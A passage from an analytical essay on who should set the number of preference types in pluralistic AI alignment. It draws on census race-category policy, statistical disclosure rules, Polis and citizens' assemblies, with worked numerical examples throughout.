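The 2024 revision remains formally in force, but the government has delayed it and may abandon it. NT Lakis' *OMB Delays Agencies' Race and Ethnicity Action Plans to March 2027* gives September 2029 as the deadline for compliance, six months later than the original. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported in December that officials were considering not using the new categories. TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use them in the 2027 American Community Survey, its large annual survey, and said it would keep the 1997 standards.

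In September the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the decennial census, starting in 2030. In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the Bureau argues that the census should be "colorblind" because its constitutional purpose is to divide seats in Congress among the states. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the Bureau also expects a shorter form to encourage more people to respond, and that it could still ask about race in other surveys. Civil rights advocates object that greater reliance on government records would let officials, not respondents, determine people's race. The Bureau hasn't said whether records would replace people's own answers.

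Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal, counted 149,928 comments by the time the consultation closed on 2 November. An analysis of the 52,424 comments published by mid-October found that 86% opposed the proposal, but people who choose to comment are not a representative sample. The Bureau must tell Congress by 1 April 2027 which topics the census will cover. Legal challenges are expected, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

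Part of the dispute is about how many categories to use. TPM quotes the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, which argues that the more finely the government sorts people, the more grievances it can generate. Supporters of the 2024 standard answer that finer data can reveal problems such as a language barrier that keeps eligible people from claiming food assistance. The 2015 test could show which form produced more usable answers, but not whether the government should sort people this way.

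### What a broad category can hide

The 3.5 million people who reported MENA descent made up only 1.5% of the White category, so they had almost no effect on its averages. If their unemployment rate had been 10 percentage points higher than that of everyone else in the category, the overall rate would have risen by just 0.15 points.

A separate MENA category would solve that problem, but it would also combine populations with very different ages. The Census Bureau gives these national figures for 2020:

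| Population | Under 18 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| All MENA | 26% | 11% |
| Yemeni | 42% | under 5% |
| Iranian | 17% | 18% |

Suppose a city official uses the MENA average to plan school places for a district with 10,000 Yemeni residents. The official will expect 2,600 children, but if the residents match the national figures for Yemenis, there will be 4,200. In a district with 10,000 Iranian residents, there would be only 1,700.

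Yemenis don't have a checkbox in the 2024 standard either, because they are not among the six largest MENA groups, though they can write in their answer. Choosing checkboxes by group size therefore leaves out one of the groups that the average describes worst. A new preference type can likewise combine people who differ greatly.

### Why agencies merge or withhold small groups

OMB explains that small samples make estimates less precise, make real differences between groups harder to detect, and increase the risk to privacy. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes 20 from some group, and half of the 20 support a policy. The standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the group's true support could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%.

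The privacy risk comes from tables that describe only a few people. If a county has three Yemeni households and a table shows that all three receive benefits, their neighbours learn something about each of them. Leaving that cell blank may not be enough, because a reader can subtract the other groups from the total, so agencies often withhold a second cell. A developer who publishes results for both K = 2 and K = 3 could expose a small group in the same way. If 18 of the 45 people in the merged "brief" type prefer some response, and 11 of the 37 who simply like brevity do, then seven of the eight plain-language readers must prefer it.

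Directive 15 leaves the minimum cell size to each agency. The agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, bars researchers who use its records from publishing any count of patients from 1 to 10, or any percentage that would reveal one, because people in small cells are easier to recognise. For the sake of precision, US health statisticians have also long marked death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths as unreliable. The chance variation in a count of 20 is about 1/√20, or 22%. If we applied these minimums to annotators, the original eight plain-language readers would fall below both. The sixteen in the larger sample would meet the privacy minimum but not the precision minimum.

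A minimum cell size restricts only what an agency publishes. People in a withheld cell still count toward the total. When agencies have to merge categories to reach a minimum, OMB tells them to label the result with the names of all the merged categories instead of "other". A developer who knew about the plain-language readers could do the same and call the merged type "brief answers or plain language". Anyone using the model could then see that its reward function averages two different preferences.

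Agencies also limit changes so that they can compare figures over time. The principles behind the 1997 revision called for a crosswalk, a way to convert figures between the old and new categories. Detailed categories must add up to the main ones, so an agency can collect more detail and still compare its totals with older figures. Mixture models lack this property, because refitting with a higher K can move people between all the types. A developer could still publish a crosswalk showing how many annotators moved from each old type to each new one. Splitting one type and leaving the rest unchanged would keep the types comparable, but it might fit the data less well.

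Without such care, a change of method can look like a change in the population. The number of Americans who reported two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, or from 2.9% of the population to 10.2%. Contreras notes that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to better question design, coding and processing. Even small changes in wording can affect how people answer. When researchers added a note telling people they could report more than one group, considerably fewer people reported more than one, and OMB left the note out.

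### Whether classifying people changes them

In *Making Up People* (1986) and later work, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people can change them. People learn how others classify them and adjust their behaviour, and experts then have to revise the classification. Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality disorder. As doctors and the media publicised the condition, more patients received the diagnosis, and they reported more personalities than earlier patients had.

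Census categories could have a similar effect if people come to think of themselves in the terms a form offers. The rise in multiracial answers looks like an example, but the changes in method make it weak evidence. In other cases, people identified as a group before the form had a category for them. Native Hawaiians objected to their classification before they had their own category, and OMB says MENA groups had long asked for one.

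Hacking also allowed that a classification can affect people through the way institutions treat them, even if they don't know about it. Preference types could therefore cause looping even if nobody tells people which type they belong to. Suppose a developer assigns the plain-language readers to the "brief" type and later collects new comparisons between answers from that type's model. If those answers rarely differ in plainness, the readers will have few chances to show that they prefer plain language.

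The threshold formula shows how large this effect could be. In the example with 200 annotators, 15% of the comparisons were between plain and idiomatic answers, and the readers had to supply 5.1% of the data to get their own type under AIC. If only 2% of the new comparisons were of that kind, the threshold would rise to about 38%, and the readers would appear to have joined the "brief" type although their preferences hadn't changed.

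This loop is in the data and can occur even if people's preferences stay the same. Their preferences might also change if they got used to short answers or stopped asking questions that need long ones, but that is a conjecture. A developer can weaken the loop by sometimes showing people answers from other types' models. Telling people their type would let them object to it, but could also cause the kind of looping that Hacking described, since someone who learns that they are classed as "brief" may start choosing shorter answers.

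### How far inferred types resemble named categories

Census categories have public names and definitions, and people usually choose their own. The eight plain-language readers, however, can't look up the definition of the "brief" type or correct their assignment to it. But Directive 15 also allows agencies to take a person's race from existing records, or to have an observer judge it when the person can't report it. In those cases, it calls for agencies to disclose how they obtained the information and doesn't require an observer to record the detailed categories.

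The disclosure rule would suit preference types well, since all of them are inferred. The case for using fewer categories applies less well to them, because an observer judging someone's ancestry by sight has little evidence, whereas a developer may have hundreds of a person's choices.

Those choices are evidence of what people prefer, but they don't reveal who the people are. Suppose 80 of a system's 1,000 users read English as a second language. If 90% of those 80 and 10% of the other 920 prefer plain wording, the type that prefers it contains 72 second-language readers and 92 other people. A developer who named this type "second-language readers" would be wrong about 56% of its members. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that a component that predicts choices well may not correspond to any stable community or social group. It recommends checking the meaning of such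 labels with people instead of inferring it from how well the components separate.

In the same survey, Wu and Bodhwani describe named groups as an incomplete solution because members of a demographic group can differ widely and a label's meaning can change from one survey to another. They consider such labels most useful for defining a population and checking how a model treats it, not for assuming that its members share one view. A developer could combine the two approaches by inferring types from choices and then measuring how well the model serves each named group. This would show whether second-language readers were badly served even if no type matched them.

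People can also belong to several census categories at once. The simplest way to report them is as a single multiracial group, but OMB warns that this group could absorb over half of the people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native. It tells agencies to combine this method with another, such as counting each person in every category they chose. A mixture model that assigns each annotator to one type can't count anyone twice. If one type prefers plain language and another prefers detailed answers, an annotator who likes both still has to be put in one of them. Assigning probabilities doesn't solve this, because a 50% chance of belonging to each type expresses uncertainty about which one is right, not full membership of both.

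Dividing people more finely, whether into named groups or inferred types, makes it easier to mistake chance differences for real ones. Suppose 60% of a population supports a proposal, and support is the same in every group. A researcher surveys 1,000 people and divides them by two sexes, four age bands and five religions, which makes 40 groups of 25. Chance alone will typically put about 40 percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest observed support. A developer who trained a model to reproduce these figures would teach it disagreements that don't exist.

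Wu and Bodhwani say that a dataset with age, sex and religion fields may still contain too few people to estimate opinion in each combination. They recommend reporting the number of people in each group and comparing coarse and fine estimates on the same questions, and they suggest testing the model on combinations it hasn't seen. In the 40-group example, a developer could leave out one combination of age, sex and religion, predict its support from the other 39, and compare the prediction with what its members said. Because true support is the same in every group, the overall figure of 60% would usually predict the missing group better than a model that had learned the chance differences. A developer who found this should use the coarser division.

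## Who should set the number of types

In most published systems, the researchers who build the model also decide how many preference types it has. Some use the number of groups they simulated, some compute a selection criterion, and some accept a limit built into their software. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) fixes the number at two by dividing users into a majority and a minority. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice to the organisation that deploys the system.

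| Work | Number of types | What fixed the number |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues (MaxMin-RLHF) | 2 | The researchers had simulated two groups |
| Li and colleagues (MoPLEx) | 4 and 12 | The researchers had built these numbers into the data |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | 2 | The researchers set it in advance |
| Shen and colleagues (MiCRo) | Any | The researchers set it before training |
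| Fu and colleagues | 2 | The researchers named the groups in advance |
| Wang and colleagues (P-GRPO) | 1 to 50 tried | Accuracy, the gap between clusters and the silhouette score |
| Chen and colleagues (PAL) | Any | Accuracy on held-out data |
| Small and colleagues (Polis) | 2 to 5 | A range in the software, then the silhouette score |
| Kim, Lee and colleagues (PREC) | 2, 3 and 5 tried | The deployer's choice |

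Whoever prepares the data can also decide whose preferences are represented, before anyone chooses K. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce the annotators' judgements of each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. If all 100 annotators judged every pair, the eight plain-language readers would lose every vote unless the other 92 were almost evenly split. No later choice of K could recover their preferences.

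Fu and colleagues defined their majority and minority groups in advance, so their definition determined who belonged to each. Their data come from conversations in which people seeking emotional support rated a supporter's messages from one to five. The researchers counted four and five as high ratings, and placed a user in the majority if more than 60% of that user's ratings were high. This put 18.6% of conversations in the minority. They acknowledge that there is no universally accepted rule for dividing users and call their cut-off a heuristic.

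Under this definition, the minority consists of dissatisfied people, who may not share any preference. The majority gave high ratings to 94% of responses offering emotional support (such as reassurance) and 91% of more practical responses (such as suggestions). The minority gave high ratings to 44% and 33%. Both groups rated emotional support higher, and they differ most in general dissatisfaction, which the cut-off selected for. For training, Fu and colleagues ignore these labels and sort users again with an EM procedure, which also allows only two groups.

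### A number chosen by the deployer

Kim, Lee and colleagues designed PREC for robots such as exoskeletons, which help people walk. They describe it as "letting the deployer set K", the number of types, to suit conditions such as how strict the regulations are. In the United States, a company that sells powered exoskeletons for medical use must validate the software, analyse its risks and evaluate the device clinically. Giving every user a separate policy would make that work very expensive.

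The researchers tested PREC on 30 simulated users in four virtual environments where a jointed body learns to move. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability, energy efficiency and a regular gait, and labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. The researchers used an EM procedure to sort the users into two, three or five clusters and trained one policy for each cluster. They measured the users' mean welfare, the geometric mean (which penalises inequality) and the mean among the worst-off 30%.

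With three or five clusters and no labelling errors, PREC did better than every alternative in all four environments and on all three measures. The alternatives included one policy for everybody and a separate policy for each user. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

The best number of policies depended on the amount of data and the measure of welfare. In one environment, separate policies gave the highest mean and geometric mean welfare once each user had supplied 500 labels. When users had supplied few, a single shared policy was the best or nearly the best for the worst-off users. Statistical criteria would not have determined the number either. In a separate test of the clustering, the average silhouette score was highest with two clusters, while the Calinski-Harabasz index was highest with three. The researchers used both only to compare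 clustering methods.

No real users took part, and Kim, Lee and colleagues leave human preferences and physical robots to future work. Their measure of the worst off is an average over nine users, so it could also hide a few who fare much worse than the rest. If seven of the nine had a welfare of 0.6 and the other two had 0.2, the measure would be 0.51, not far below the 0.6 that would result if all nine had the higher welfare.

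The cost of validation is a legitimate reason for a deployer to keep K low, but it also gives the regulator a possibly unintended influence over K. If a regulator doubles the cost of validating each policy, a deployer with a fixed budget can afford half as many, so half as many groups can have their own policy. The regulator may not have considered which groups this would affect.

### Who shapes the groups in Polis

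In a public consultation, several parties influence the groups. In a study of 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each, Gelauff distinguishes the influence of the platform's developer, the convener who runs the conversation, and the participants.

The developer of Polis set the range of two to five groups and designed the software to start each regrouping from the previous one as votes arrive. Gelauff's recalculation kept the range but used only the final votes.

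| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

Where the two numbers differed, the recomputed one was higher in 33 conversations and lower in nine. Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed numbers are more correct. Still, when a convener announces that the public holds two kinds of opinion, that number may depend partly on how the software reached its final state.

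The developer also influences which votes are collected. Polis normally decides which statement to show next using a formula that gives a statement with ten agreements 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements, if they are equally far from the centre of the opinion map. A statement that early participants reject may therefore never reach the people who would have supported it.

Conveners wrote a median of 23 opening statements. In about half of the conversations with a known moderation policy, participants saw a new statement only if the convener had approved it. Polis excludes rejected statements when it forms groups, so if a convener rejects every statement on a subject, Polis can't detect groups that differ only on that subject.

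How much participants vote also affects the groups. Across all the conversations, at least a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and few came back. Polis excludes people with fewer than seven votes unless they have voted on everything available. This rule may exclude more people than choosing anywhere from two to five groups would affect, and many conveners probably don't know about it.

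Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after voting closes. That would let them choose the number of groups, but they could also see the results before choosing.

### Comparing the candidates

Seven kinds of decision-maker could plausibly set K. The table gives a rough judgement of each in a typical case.

| Candidate | Competence | Stake in the outcome | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Cost |
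|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strong on the data, weaker on local needs | Sales and reputation | Pays for each extra type | Mainly to owners and customers | Low |
| Deployer | Knows the users, but may lack the data | Sales or quality of service | Pays to validate and run each policy | To customers, and sometimes a regulator | Low |
| Annotators | Know their own preferences | Small, unless they use the system | May depend on the developer for work | None to users | Moderate |
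| Users | Know which answers help them | Largest | May favour their own group | None to other users | Moderate |
| Independent experts | Strong on the data | Small | Depends on who pays them | Weak without a public mandate | Moderate |
| Regulator | Strong on law, variable on modelling | Indirect | Political pressure | To the legislature and courts | High |
| Citizens' assembly | Needs expert help | Shared with the public | Usually small | Weak once it disbands | High |

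The developer and the deployer have the most practical control over the number of types. The deployer usually knows more about the people who will use the system, such as whether they are lawyers or language students. But a deployer that receives five finished reward functions without the annotators' individual choices can only merge them, so the developer sets the maximum K and the deployer chooses a number up to it.

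Both also have a financial reason to choose too few types, because they bear the whole cost of a type and receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a plain-language type would cost $100,000 a year and be worth $10 a year to each of 20,000 users, or $200,000 in total. If only 1,000 of those users would otherwise leave, and each brings in $20 a year, adding the type would preserve $20,000 in revenue and the developer would lose $80,000 a year, even though the type's benefits are twice its cost.

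### Whether annotators have authority or supply evidence

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that annotators can extend the designers' own judgements to new cases, provide evidence about facts or about a community's preferences, or exercise authority over how a system should behave. A developer might say that annotators have already settled the number of types, K, because their choices reveal the types. Coyne's distinction offers a way to test this claim.

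These roles imply different ways of treating disagreement. If annotators only extend the designers' judgements, their dissent is an error and one reward function is enough. Coyne finds this approach in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and favoured annotators who agreed with them. If annotators instead provide evidence of what a community prefers, their dissent is part of what the developer wants to measure, and several types may describe it better than one. If they have authority, the developer also owes them a fair way of settling their disagreements.

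Coyne argues that annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the designers consent to it. Most annotation projects don't meet these conditions. Even where they do, annotators have authority only over the questions they answer. An annotator who picks a plain answer over an idiomatic one has not decided whether plain-language readers should have their own type. Annotators' choices between responses are therefore evidence about what K should be, rather than a binding decision.

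A developer could let annotators choose K by telling them which groups each value would merge and agreeing to follow their choice. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a "mini-legislature". As in a legislature, the majority could outvote a minority. For example, 92 annotators who would gain nothing from a third type might vote against adding one for the other eight.

Coyne also warns that developers could claim to have handed a decision to others while keeping most of the control, and so appear less responsible for any harm. This criticism would apply to a company that advertised its representative sample of annotators but set K to 2 without consulting them.

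Some choices don't need democratic authority. Coyne would mostly leave style to the designers, since companies have a legitimate interest in how their models address users, but favours binding public input on how models handle political controversy. Plain wording is harder to classify as style than a cheerful tone is, because the plain-language readers can't use the system safely if they can't follow its answer about a medicine. They therefore have a stronger claim to a say than Coyne's treatment of style suggests.

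### Choices that users never see

Users have the largest stake in the number of types, but they can't help choose it if they don't know there is a choice. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) studied a similar problem in which two people ask a language model for one joint recommendation. In one case, one person rated option C at 1 out of 10 and the other rated it at 9, while both rated option D at 4. C has the higher total, but D is better for the person who rated C at 1.

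Du gave three models 1,200 conflicts of this kind, half with made-up ratings and half with real film ratings. The instructions left open who should choose the aggregation rule, reserved that choice for the users, or gave it to the model. The table shows how often each model recommended a single option without asking the users anything further.

| Who chooses the rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
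|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The users | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| The model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the users kept the choice, the models' responses nearly always included an explanation of which option each approach would favour and a question about which approach the users wanted. The instructions were to consult the users, so this result is less revealing than the one for the unstated condition. In that condition, nobody had raised the trade-off, and the models almost always settled it themselves.

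The models did not follow a common rule when given the choice. On the film ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the higher total in 58.3% of conflicts, Claude Sonnet 5 in 40.5% and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 86.0%. All three could apply either rule perfectly when told which to use. In a separate test, repeating the same prompt changed the chosen option in 8% to 20% of cases.

Du did not study the number of preference types, but users have less control over it than over the trade-offs an assistant makes. They can tell an assistant to leave a trade-off to them, but they can't reserve the choice of K for themselves because the developer fixes it before the conversation starts. In practice, they are always in the condition where nobody has raised the question. A developer could improve this by publishing K and a description of each type, and by letting people switch types, although the developer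 would still decide which types exist.

### Experts, regulators and citizens' assemblies

Independent experts could check whether a third type reappears in a second sample and whether the developer has described its members accurately. Their expertise does not determine how much the developer should spend on a small group. They would also need funding and appointments that the developer doesn't control.

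A regulator can demand data and penalise false reports, which experts without legal powers cannot do. But no single K would suit an exoskeleton, a writing assistant and a medical chatbot, so a regulator would do better to require a sound procedure for choosing K than to set K itself. Governments also have political interests in how finely they divide people, as the dispute over Directive 15 shows.

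A citizens' assembly has fewer interests of its own. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes the Kultur Komitee in the Swiss city of Winterthur, which distributed 381,500 francs of cultural funding. The organisers invited 300 randomly selected residents and 37 accepted. The members voted on 56 shortlisted projects, and a screen showed them which ones an algorithm would fund with different budgets. They let the algorithm allocate half the money and decided the other half by discussion.

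The case is encouraging because ordinary residents decided how much to rely on a technical procedure after seeing what it would do. But the organisers, rather than the members, had already set the number of discussion groups at six. They formed the groups from the members' votes by cutting a two-dimensional map of opinions into slices with about the same number of people in each. Three members who shared a view would therefore have been grouped with others, however unusual that view was.

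A small assembly can also include no one from a small group. If plain-language readers are 8% of the population, a random sample of 37 people will include none of them about 5% of the time. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the chance is 69%. The risk is higher for groups whose members are less likely to accept an invitation, and seven in eight people invited in Winterthur did not take part.

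*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that collective alignment depends on whether affected communities have authority over the procedure, including what to measure and how to aggregate disagreement, rather than on any particular tool. By that standard, an assembly that only chose the number of types from a list would have limited authority, because whoever wrote the list would already have decided what to measure.

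### A division of labour

Each candidate lacks something important, so it would be sensible to divide the work. Analysts would report which values of K are defensible and who would be absorbed into a larger group under each value. An accountable body would choose among those values, and people affected by the choice could contest it. This resembles Richard Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report probabilities and leave decisions to others, but adds a right to object.

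Suppose the analysts produce this report for the original 100 annotators. The figures here are invented, and each entry is the share of held-out choices that the model predicts correctly.

| K | The 55 who like detail | The 37 who like brevity | The 8 plain-language readers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 52% | 45% | 61.3% |
| 2 | 74% | 73% | 50% | 71.7% |
| 3 | 74% | 73% | 72% | 73.5% |
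| 4 | 74% | 72% | 71% | 73.0% |

The analysts can reject K = 1 because every group does better with two types, and K = 4 because no group gains from a fourth type and two lose slightly. The accountable body then has to choose between two types and three. With two, the model predicts the plain-language readers' choices no better than chance. Adding a third type lets it predict their choices about as well as everyone else's, but the developer has to pay for another policy.

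The third type adds less than two percentage points to overall accuracy, but the size of that gain depends on whose preferences the average is meant to represent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* argues that a developer has to state that choice explicitly. If plain-language readers were 30% of the system's users instead of 8%, the third type would raise overall accuracy by 6.6 points. The analysts should therefore report the figures for the people who will use the system as well as for the annotators.

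Who should set the number of types depends on how the types are used. If users can switch between types and the deployer can easily add another, a manager who publishes their reasons and answers complaints may be accountable enough. If the types determine a single policy that handles political questions for a whole country, a regulator or an assembly should choose.

A right to contest the choice needs a remedy. For example, a credible complaint could oblige the developer to refit the model with one more type and publish the effect on every group. If the complainants gained a lot and nobody else lost much, the developer would have to add the type or explain why not.

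### Strategic choice, delay and hidden groups

A body that knows which decision each K would produce can choose the K that gives the decision it wants. In the earlier example of groups A, B and C under equal weighting, someone who favoured statement 1 could make it win by choosing two types instead of three, and could truthfully say that the data allowed that choice. Conveners who followed Gelauff's advice would have the same opportunity in the 42 conversations where the reported and recomputed numbers differ.

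The body could guard against this by choosing K before it learns which statements win, while still seeing how well each value of K represents each group. Members can often guess which side a new group will take, so the analysts should also publish the winner at every defensible K after the choice is made. If the winner changes, the body should debate the two statements openly instead of letting the number of types decide between them.

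Analysts could also manipulate the result by choosing too narrow a range. They should give their reasons for rejecting a value before they see the results, and let independent experts repeat the analysis. The experts would need confidential access to the data, since publishing the choices of eight people could identify those people.

A practical objection to involving anyone outside the company is that it takes time. The Kultur Komitee first met in September 2023 and made its final decisions in April 2024, while a developer might retrain a reward model every month. The accountable body could avoid this delay by setting a standing rule, which might require a new type whenever that type raises a group's accuracy by at least 10 points, lowers no other group's by more than two, and rests on at least 500 comparisons. If each of the 100 annotators judged 100 pairs, the type for plain-language readers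 would rest on 800 comparisons and meet the rule, so the developer could adopt three types without calling a meeting.

Such a rule is also a threshold, so a group with 400 comparisons would fall below it. But somebody would have chosen this threshold openly and could be asked to defend it, unlike the one implied by AIC or BIC.

Hidden groups are a more serious problem for the arrangement. The table of accuracies has a column for plain-language readers only because the example assumes that the analysts know about them. Analysts who had fitted only one and two types would have seen the 37 and the eight as a single group of 45. Analysts can look for hidden groups by fitting more types than they expect to recommend and checking which people separate from the rest. However many types they fit, another group might separate only when they add one more.

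Complaints won't reliably reveal these groups either. Suppose a system has 1,000 users, of whom 80 need plain language. If 10% of those 80 complain about the language and 1% of the other users complain about something else, the deployer will receive eight complaints from the first group and about nine from the second. Staff might not notice a pattern, particularly if some of the 80 blame their own English and others have stopped using the system.

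Organisations can complain on behalf of people who don't want to identify themselves. A language school, for example, could test the system with its students and submit the results. A regulator or independent expert could run similar tests with groups known to be at risk, including people who have stopped using the system.

Some groups will still be too small to justify a separate type. If only six people want plain wording, the developer could add a plain-language setting that works with every type. This setting would help people who know what to ask for, but not those whose preferences appear only in the answers they pick.
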